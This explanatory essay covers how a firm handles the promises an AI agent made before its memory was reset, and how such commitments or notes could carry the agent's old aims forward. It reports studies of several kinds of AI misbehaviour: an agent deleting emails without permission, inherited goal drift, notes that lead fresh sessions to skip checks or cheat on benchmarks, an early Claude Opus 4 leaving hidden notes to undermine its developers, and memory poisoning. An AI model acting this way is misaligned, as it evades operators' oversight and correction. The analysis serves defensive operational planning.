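Suppose the agent is about to write "agreed" to the buyer who wants 12% off:

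1. The mail software saves the buyer's message before the agent reads it.
2. The agent drafts its reply.
3. The software saves the exact reply, the buyer's name, the terms, the end date, the instruction that allowed the discount and a unique reference. It marks the entry "not yet sent".
4. Once the save has succeeded, the software sends the reply.
5. The software marks the entry "sent".

If the operator resets the agent between steps 3 and 4, the firm has a record of a promise that nobody has received, and it can either send the reply or cancel it. If the reset comes between steps 4 and 5, the buyer has the promise but the entry is still marked "not yet sent", so the software should check the mail server's log for the reference before sending anything again. Sending the reply before saving the entry would leave the firm briefly bound by a promise it had no record of.

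Saving a record delays each message slightly, which hardly matters for email. Deciding which messages to save is harder. Software that saves only the messages a classifier recognises as promises will lose any promises the classifier misses. Saving every outgoing message and classifying them later is safer, but it means holding more personal data.

### What signed payment records prove

For purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, already creates a signed record. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If no person will be present at the purchase, the user signs an "open" mandate in advance, limiting what the agent may do. *Agent Payments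 Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, and the agent signs the final purchase with the matching private key.

The merchant also signs the basket, which signals that it will fulfil the order. In UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry these mandates, the buyer's signature covers the merchant's, so neither side can later change the terms without detection.

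These records are good evidence of the exact terms, the keys that signed them, and whether the purchase was within the user's limits. The merchant may have the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the payment companies may have the payment mandate and its receipt, so a firm could recover a purchase's terms from them after a reset. But the specification doesn't require anyone to keep the records for any length of time or provide an automatic way to request them. It also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

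AP2 would help with few of the purchasing agent's commitments, because the refund, the discount and the freelancer's arrangement never went through a checkout. Neither did the 400 units, if the agent ordered them by email. For consumers' card payments, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the technical body EMVCo is developing a way for merchants and card issuers to look up what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

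AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't approve several purchases under the same authority. After a reset, an instance that has the mandate and the key but no record of using them could break this rule without knowing it. The specification recommends short expiry dates, and an operator should also withdraw any open mandates before a reset.

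### A shared record of the whole deal

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes Talea, a system that covers negotiation as well as payment. Agents exchange signed messages over the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. In the paper's example, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption. One hotel offers 120 rooms at 640 dirhams each, the airline proposes 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of 600. The airline's acceptance must cite a digital fingerprint of the 600-dirham offer, so nobody can later attach it to a different version.

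The design applies the output-commit rule to the airline's money. Before sending the acceptance, the airline's software reserves 72,000 dirhams and saves the reservation, the acceptance and the evidence of authority in a single step. If the hotel hasn't answered by the deadline, the airline keeps the money reserved, because the hotel may have sent a confirmation that hasn't arrived yet. In a simplified model that Eberhardt and Habiba ran, releasing the money at the deadline could leave a confirmed booking without funding. Similarly, if a fresh instance searches for an agreement and finds nothing, it can't conclude that there was no deal.

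A valid signature shows which account's key signed a message. It doesn't show that the account's owner has authority to bind a company, or that the message is true. Talea would add checks on authority, with each organisation running its own software, but this part exists only as a design. The working test system passes messages between agents and rebuilds conversations. In one exercise, a weather agent used the rebuilt history to answer a follow-up question after a restart.

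Eberhardt and Habiba don't claim that a shared record works better than ordinary signed messages. Competing hotels mustn't see each other's prices, so each hotel has only its own conversation, as it would by email. They think the record may still help inside the airline, where a finance agent that arrives later could use a signed private record to find all three hotel deals. A fresh instance also arrives late, so it might benefit in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

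### Carrying obligations through compaction

An agent can also lose a promise when software compacts a long conversation into a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue, and it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. In wider tests, the compaction methods kept 17% of such instructions on average. A separate program that listed the instructions and added them to the summary kept more than 90%.

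*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested stronger models on long tasks and found that compaction keeps information the agent can reread from disk but drops some of the rules it can't reread. Both studies concern instructions to the agent, but a promise to a customer is probably at similar risk.

*Pack Light, CarryOn* (Lu, McAuley and Zhang, 2026) describes CarryOn, a system that keeps an agent's open obligations, limits and current goals in a section apart from the finished work. When the researchers hid that section from the agent, its average score on 40 computer tasks fell from 55.9% to 44.0%. The drop shows that the section is useful, but the test didn't measure how much of the benefit comes from the obligations. Those obligations were also parts of the task, such as classifying a paper's authors, rather than promises to outsiders.

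Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, use "commitment" for anything that could change whether a later answer is correct. They propose giving every entry a link to its source and a confidence score. If an important entry has a low score, the software keeps the original message. The firm could use the same rule for its inventory.

Such a list preserves the agent's own version of the terms, but it is not evidence of who the counterparty was, whether the agent had authority, or whether the other side agreed.

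### Who stands behind the other side's agent

The firm may find that the counterparty is another agent. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

An agent calling itself "Northgate Supplies purchasing" may have a valid signature but no connection to Northgate Supplies. The firm needs to find out which company the account belongs to and whether that company lets it make this kind of deal. It can phone the company on a number from an old invoice or a public register and ask someone there to confirm the order in writing. For a small sale, payment in advance makes most of these checks unnecessary. For the 400 units, the firm should confirm the supplier's identity before paying and send the money only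 to a bank account it has already verified.

### "You agreed to this yesterday"

A fresh instance can't rely on memory to reject a false claim, and people will take advantage of that. Even without a reset, staff briefly persuaded the shopkeeping agent in Anthropic's Project Vend that an impostor was its chief executive.

The instance should begin with open questions about what the agent agreed to, when and through which channel. A leading question such as "Is this about the 12% discount?" would give a dishonest caller the answer. If the claim is true, a flat denial could count as a refusal to perform. In a safe first reply, the instance says that the firm is checking its records, asks for a copy of the message and gives a date for an answer.

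Most business mail servers add a cryptographic signature called DKIM to every outgoing email. If the claimant sends the original email as an attachment, the firm can often use this signature to verify that its own server sent that text, even after deleting its copy. Screenshots and pasted text don't preserve the signature, and the firm may be unable to check an old message if it has since changed its keys and kept no record of the old ones. A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent had authority or that an offer became an agreement.

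How much checking is worthwhile depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let A be the loss from accepting a false claim, R the loss from refusing a true one, and p the probability that the claim is true. Accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p)A and refusing has an expected loss of pR, so a firm that can't check should accept when p is greater than A/(A + R).

| Claim | Cost of accepting if false (A) | Cost of refusing if true (R) | Accept if p is above |
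|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund | $40 | $160 in staff time and lost custom | 20% |
| $8,000 order made yesterday, payment in advance | $8,000 | $2,000 in damages | 80% |

(The second row assumes that the units are worth their price to the firm and that the supplier hasn't started work.)

If the firm thinks a refund claim is 90% likely to be true, paying it without checking has an expected cost of $4, less than the cost of ten minutes of someone's time. If the order claim is 50% likely to be true, refusing it has an expected cost of $1,000 and accepting it has an expected cost of $4,000. A $50 phone call to find out whether the claim is true costs much less than either.

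The probability can change once people learn how the firm behaves. If it pays every $40 claim without question, more people will make false ones, so it should check a random sample and watch for repeated names and accounts. The formula also works badly for losses that aren't mainly financial, such as Laura Mack's home. In those cases, the operator should keep the service going while it checks the claim.

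### Known and unknown claimants

Courts have had to decide how hard someone must look for people with a possible claim. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a New York bank that had pooled 113 small trusts asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would stop the beneficiaries from suing over how the bank had managed the money, and the bank had notified them only through a newspaper. The U.S. Supreme Court held that newspaper notice was enough for people whose interests or addresses the bank couldn't find with reasonable effort, but that the bank had to write to those whose addresses it already had.

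*Tulsa Professional Collection Services v. Pope* (1988) concerned a hospital bill owed by a man who had died. Oklahoma law barred claims against his estate filed more than two months after a newspaper notice. The Supreme Court held that if the estate knew of a creditor, or could have identified one through reasonably diligent efforts, it had to send actual notice by mail or an equally reliable method. It didn't have to send actual notice to people whose claims were only conjectural.

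These rulings apply the constitutional guarantee of due process, which restrains governments and courts, so they don't bind a private firm that resets its agent. They are still a sensible model for how much effort the firm should make. It would write to everyone in the inventory, search diligently for the rest, and use a public notice only for those it still can't identify. The notice could be a message on the firm's website, an automatic reply from the agent's old address and a recording on its old phone number. These should reach more of the right people than a newspaper notice would, because anyone following up on a promise is likely to use the channel through which they got it.

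The comparison fails in one respect, because the notices in *Mullane* and *Pope* came before a legal bar on claims, and a firm cannot impose one. If it announces that all agreements will lapse unless people write in by 31 March, it still owes its debts after that date.

### What a good notice contains

A notice should tell the recipient what the agent agreed, what has changed, who now answers for the agreement, what the recipient may choose, and by when. It should also explain what happens if the recipient doesn't reply. For the supplier, it might read:

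> On 2 March our purchasing agent ordered 400 custom units from you for $8,000. A copy of the order is attached. We have since reset the agent's memory, but the order remains in force. Dana Ruiz in our purchasing department is now responsible for it, and you can reach her through the main phone number on our earlier invoices. Please tell us if your record of the order differs from ours, or if the agent agreed anything else with you. If you would like to pause work until Dana has confirmed the specification, please tell us by 13 March and we will extend the delivery date to match. If we don't hear from you, the order continues on its present terms. Our payment details and yours have not changed.

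The supplier is no worse off if it doesn't reply to the notice. If the firm wants a lower price or a cancellation, it should ask for that separately, so that a busy supplier doesn't mistake a request for a decision. If the firm disputes a promise, it can write "our agent told you" instead of "we agreed", because the supplier could use a notice that restates the terms as evidence.

The firm should contact the supplier first, because each day of work raises the cost of a mistake. It can simply pay the customer's refund. It should notify the buyer of the discount's end date. If the agent may no longer grant discounts, the notice should also say so, to end any apparent authority. Each notice should mention only the recipient's own agreement.

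A message announcing that an agent has lost its memory and that a new person is in charge closely resembles the start of a scam. The firm should therefore send it from an address the recipient already knows, leave out links and new bank details, and name a contact the recipient can verify independently.

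## How commitments could carry a reset agent's aims forward

Operators sometimes reset an agent because it was pursuing an aim they didn't want. If they then honour the agreements it made, they may continue to advance that aim. The philosopher Derek Parfit told a story about a man who deliberately made a similar arrangement to constrain his later self.

### The Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he takes two precautions. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should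 think of him as no longer existing. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

The document carries the husband's aim forward because it takes effect automatically, even if everyone has forgotten why he signed it. His wife's promise blocks the only way to revoke it. Whether the peasants get the land therefore depends on whether he can release her from that promise.

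On the usual view, the husband can release his wife from her promise, because a person of sound mind can always waive a promise made to them, whatever it says. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. But Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel bound if she believes she made her promise to the young man and that a later self has since replaced him. In that case nobody is left to release her, just as nobody can release someone from a promise to a dead friend to look after his children.

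Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning also undermines the document. If one self can't bind another, the young man had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has also aged by perhaps twenty years, so she may be a new self who never promised anything. One possible answer is in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), where Parfit first told the story and suggested that later selves might inherit commitments, as some people think children inherit their parents'. But heirs usually inherit rights along with debts, so the middle-aged man would probably also inherit the power to release his wife from her promise.

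The purchasing agent's case is simpler because the firm owned everything from the start. Whatever the freelancer promised the agent, she promised the firm, so the firm can release her even if the agent told her to ignore later instructions.

A memory reset also differs from what happened to the Russian, who remembers his plan but no longer believes in it. A fresh instance remembers nothing, but it usually runs on the same model with the same instructions, so it might find the old plan sensible if somebody explained it. An agent might therefore need only a reminder to carry its aim forward, without having to bind its later self as the young Russian did.

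### Four routes through one weekly report

Suppose the firm reset the purchasing agent because it had been undercutting a rival on every product, even at a loss. The freelancer's $200 weekly report is part of the scheme. It lists the rival's prices and recommends which of the firm's prices to cut. Her arrangement could keep the undercutting going after the reset in four ways.

| Route | What happens | What it requires | What would reveal it | What would stop it |
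|---|---|---|---|---|
| A counterparty reminds the fresh instance | She writes, "As agreed, here are this week's cuts" | She knows the plan, and the instance accepts her account of it | Messages that mention a plan nobody at the firm approved | Sending such messages to a person before the instance acts |
| Others carry on without the agent | She sends the cuts to a web contractor, who applies them | People or software that can act without the agent | Invoices, and price changes that nobody at the firm ordered | Telling everyone involved to stop, and removing their access |
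| Terms make stopping costly | Her contract requires 12 weeks' notice | An agent with authority to agree such terms | Reading the contract | Paying for the notice period without using the reports |
| The fresh instance reads a record as its own goal | It finds a note saying "stay below the rival's prices" | A record that survives the reset | The instance justifies a price cut by citing the note | Recording what the firm owes without presenting the old purpose as an instruction |

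The freelancer doesn't have to care about undercutting anyone. She may remind the instance only because she wants someone to use her work. Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that a reminder can be enough, since five of their six models usually went ahead with a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to. (Somebody could also invent an old plan, and the firm can check for that as it would check any other claim about the past.)

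When other people carry on without the agent, the fresh instance's good behavior makes no difference because it isn't involved. The web contractor, or another agent in the same role, may not know that the firm has reset anything. *Work Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that do professional work, points out that some work remains due even when no agent is running. This work can be harder to end than it sounds. Ding and colleagues found that research on persistent agents rarely tests whether a cancelled obligation stops influencing what an agent does.

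Costly terms are less of an obstacle to dropping the plan than they seem. Suppose undercutting loses the firm $1,000 a week. If the manager thinks the contract obliges the firm to keep cutting prices, the firm will lose $12,000 on sales over the 12 weeks and pay the freelancer $2,400. If the manager pays her and ignores the reports, the firm loses only the $2,400. The notice clause protects her income, but it protects the plan only if the firm mistakenly believes that paying for her reports means it must act on them.

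### Planned and accidental persistence

Each of these routes could arise by design or by accident. An agent that expects a reset might deliberately shape a commitment so that its aim survives the reset, as the young Russian did. An agent might also order a weekly report just because it wants one, and nobody thinks to cancel the order after the reset.

The freelancer's emails may look the same in both versions, though unusual terms are a clue to the agent's motive. Twelve weeks' notice is fairly ordinary, but asking her to disregard later instructions from the firm makes little sense unless the agent expected the firm to change its mind. The agent's own notes are better evidence of why it agreed to something, which is another reason to copy them before the reset.

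The firm has to end the freelancer's contract whether it came about by accident or because the agent planned ahead, and it can then check for similar contracts. If the agent planned ahead, a fresh instance on the same model might do so again, so the firm should also reconsider which model it uses and what it lets the agent agree to.

### How near the evidence comes

No published study appears to have tested whether commitments can carry an agent's aims across a memory reset. In a direct test, researchers would give an agent an aim, let it make arrangements with outsiders, delete its memory, and give the fresh instance different instructions. They would then measure how far events still served the old aim, compared with runs in which the first agent had made no arrangements. Tang and colleagues note that existing tests of whether agents act on earlier intentions assume the agent is still running,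 so those tests don't address this question.

Closer evidence comes from agents that take over a predecessor's work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated hedge fund from *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025). The agent's instructions told it to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to favour the environment. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, followed the stakeholders. The newer models kept to maximising profit almost perfectly for 30 steps.

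The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's transcript and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted their predecessor's goal and usually moved further towards it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

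In another version, the instructions told the predecessor to minimise emissions for a time and then return to profit. Most of the successors worked out that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the environmental shares the predecessor had bought. This result is the most like the freelancer's report, because the new agent has the right goal but leaves the old agent's arrangements in place. Clearer instructions sometimes helped, and GPT-5-mini improved most when told that the whole budget, including shares it already held, had to serve the goal. An operator should therefore give a fresh instance its new goal and also tell it to review existing arrangements.

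An agent can also keep pursuing a goal from its earlier work. Menon and colleagues ran each model for 15 steps with profit as the goal, then edited its instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models mostly switched to the new goal.

The results were milder in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to put the sickest first. When models continued from the transcript of a predecessor that had given in to this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept straying noticeably from the assigned goal. The researchers suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though the models may also have had views about which patients should come first. Both settings offered only two goals to choose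 between, and the models are now about a year old or more. A full memory reset would also delete the transcript, so these experiments mainly apply to handoffs and partial resets.

In a study of why agents drift, Arike and colleagues found less drift after a long stretch of meaningless filler than after a history of repetitive replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of what came before. More recent work suggests that replacing a transcript with a short note is not safer, although this earlier result might seem to imply that it is.

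*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested notes that agents wrote for later sessions. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent finished the job and wrote a note. A fresh session of the same model then received the note along with an unrelated, high-stakes task that called for a check before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the kind of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without a note, both models skipped it in less than 1% of runs. When the fresh session received the raw transcript instead, the rates ranged from 10% to 60%, and in most comparisons the note did more harm than the transcript.

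Passing requests also became goals in the notes. When the user said only "you should prioritize speed here", 77% to 99% of the notes, depending on the model, recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to the task at hand.

Liang and colleagues express the error in terms of scope. A note is too broad if it covers situations in which the original conversation doesn't justify the behaviour. Suppose the firm had told the old agent to match the rival's prices during a one-week sale, and the agent wrote "match the rival's prices". A fresh instance that followed this note exactly would be wrong for 51 weeks of the year. An agent can also go wrong with an accurate note, by applying it in situations that the note doesn't cover. Reading the notes may therefore not be enough to catch the problem. Raters' judgments of how broad each note was didn't consistently predict how often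 agents acted unsafely.

Notes can affect newer models' behavior too. Notes from legitimate software maintenance raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed. But when the notes came from users who had asked for tougher criticism, Fable 5 reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

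These notes recorded what a user wanted, and none recorded a promise to an outsider. The experiments are still the best support for the fourth route, because they used fresh sessions and nobody intended the old instruction to spread.

Chen and colleagues found a related fault when they audited the long-term memory of two agents. Of the stored proposals that a user had never acknowledged, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed facts. When a proposal had limits, one of the agents kept them only 4% to 11% of the time. If the old purchasing agent had only suggested undercutting the rival, a fresh instance might read that the firm had agreed to do so everywhere and indefinitely.

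There is much less evidence of deliberate planning. In May 2025, Anthropic published findings from tests that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran on an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model sometimes left hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions, though Apollo said these and similar attempts would probably have failed in practice. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and the early version was unusually willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault that Anthropic later reduced. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final version, but judged from similar scenarios that this version behaved much like other models.

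The hidden notes show that a model can try to influence its successors when a test pushes it to. They don't show that it would use a commitment to do so, since the notes were for other instances and involved no counterparty. In tests described in the same report, the released model generally continued an unauthorised project when told that an earlier instance had started it, although models generally avoided starting one. Anthropic thinks the model continued these projects because it deferred too readily to its user, who in these tests was a past instance of itself.

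People can also preserve something a system would otherwise lose. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) draws on hundreds, perhaps thousands, of social media accounts. Many of the account owners believed they had awakened a persona in a chatbot, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some saved files describing the persona so that it could re-emerge later, and shared guides to making such files. Others moved their persona to another company's model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, its users campaigned against the decision, and OpenAI restored the model within days.

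Like the Russian's wife, these users stayed loyal to a particular character despite the operator's decision. Their campaign also made stopping harder without any contract. But they mostly preserved a personality and its mystical interests. Lopez thinks the pattern most likely emerged without anyone planning it. Critics replying to the post objected that the parasite comparison neglects the users' beliefs, since people who think they are helping a sentient being have an obvious motive of their own. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, calls the earlier discussion "fairly descriptive" and asks what the comparison predicts.

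Lopez's account is one person's reading of public posts, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show that the first route can work when the people on the other side want it to. A freelancer who wants her $200 has much less reason to help continue an agent's plan.

### How worried an operator should be

A sceptic could reasonably object that most commitments have nothing to do with an agent's hidden aims. The customer wants a refund, and the supplier wants to be paid for 400 units. To carry an aim forward deliberately, an agent would have to foresee the reset, choose an arrangement that would outlast it, and find someone willing to agree to it. Even then, the firm could find the arrangement in its invoices and cancel it by phone.

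Agents are also unreliable at leaving instructions for their successors. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent moved database tables one at a time, started a long job and left a note for a reader who couldn't see its conversation. The note was good enough to answer four questions about the work in all 20 runs after 10 tables, in 15 of 20 after 50, and in only 1 of 20 after 200. This supports the sceptic less than the 1 in 20 result might suggest, because in 17 of the 19 failures the note omitted only the number of tables moved. It still correctly gave the current job, the next table and a setting the agent had to keep using, which is most of what a successor needs to carry on.

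The sceptic's argument holds for deliberate planning, but an aim can persist without anyone intending it to. GPT-4o-mini did not plan for its successors to hold environmental shares, but they held them anyway. The freelancer will keep sending recommendations until someone tells her to stop. Being able to inspect an arrangement helps only if someone does so, and a firm that doesn't know about the undercutting has no reason to question a $200 invoice.

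On this evidence, an agent could deliberately use commitments to carry its aims past a reset, but nobody has demonstrated this. Its aims are much more likely to persist by accident, especially when notes survive the reset or when other people can act without the agent. The damage depends on what the arrangement can do by itself. If a person reads the freelancer's report before anyone changes a price, the report wastes a little money, but if the contractor applies her cuts automatically, the firm goes on losing $1,000 a week. An operator with limited time should start with the arrangements that spend money or change something without anyone's approval.

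### Paying the freelancer without keeping the plan

In the freelancer's case, the firm can keep its agent's promises, as fairness requires, and still end what the agent was doing, which was the reason for the reset. She is owed her fee and her notice period, but she has no right to insist that the firm cut its prices.

The firm can therefore pay what it owes and end the work. If it hasn't paid for two reports, it owes her $400 for those and $2,400 for the 12 weeks' notice, or $2,800 in all. During the notice period, it can ask her to do nothing or to write about something more useful. It should also tell the web contractor to ignore her recommendations, because paying her doesn't affect any instructions the contractor already has.

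A named member of staff should take over the relationship with the freelancer. If the fresh instance answered her mail, it would see her descriptions of the old plan, and a polite question about "this week's cuts" might be enough to restart that plan. The instance can still make the payments, for which it needs only a record with the instruction "pay $200 every Friday until 28 May". This would follow the recommendation in *Work Agents* that an agent's memory keep a user's goals separate from existing commitments and from what the agent has authority to do. The staff member should keep the full history, including the old purpose, because somebody has to judge whether any part of the arrangement is worth continuing.

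Some counterparties want the promised act itself. If the young Russian had promised the land to the peasants directly, neither he nor his wife could have cancelled the promise, because it would have belonged to the peasants. Similarly, the discount of 12% may have been part of the undercutting, but the firm still has to honour whatever part of it is binding on the buyer's behalf, or pay damages instead. This doesn't defeat the reset, which was meant to stop an agent from pursuing the aim. Honouring a debt of fixed size doesn't involve finding new customers to undercut or adjusting methods when the rival responds. The firm should renew the discount only if it decides for itself that the price makes sense.

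### When stopping would hurt someone

Paying and stopping is a poor solution when someone depends on the service. Take again the clinic whose agent books patients' rides to dialysis, and suppose an attacker planted an instruction in the agent's memory to give all bookings to one taxi company. The clinic discovered this and reset the agent. One patient has three rides a week booked with that company for the next two months, at $60 each. Cancelling them would end the attacker's scheme immediately, but the patient would miss treatment.

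The clinic should put a person in charge before it cancels any rides. That person keeps the existing rides, books another company, confirms that the first replacement car has arrived, and only then cancels the rest. If this takes two weeks, the favoured company gets six more rides, worth $360. The clinic should accept that cost, even though it serves the planted aim in the meantime. If the taxi company was behind the attack, the clinic has more reason to hurry, perhaps by having a staff member drive the patient, and it may be able to recover the money later.

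The company might also be the only one nearby with a wheelchair lift. The rides may then have to continue for as long as the patient needs them, and the bookings will look the same as they did under the old agent. But they no longer serve the attacker's aim, because a person now chooses the company for the patient's sake and can switch if another one buys a suitable vehicle. The other patients can use any taxi, so they should move to whichever company the clinic would normally have chosen.
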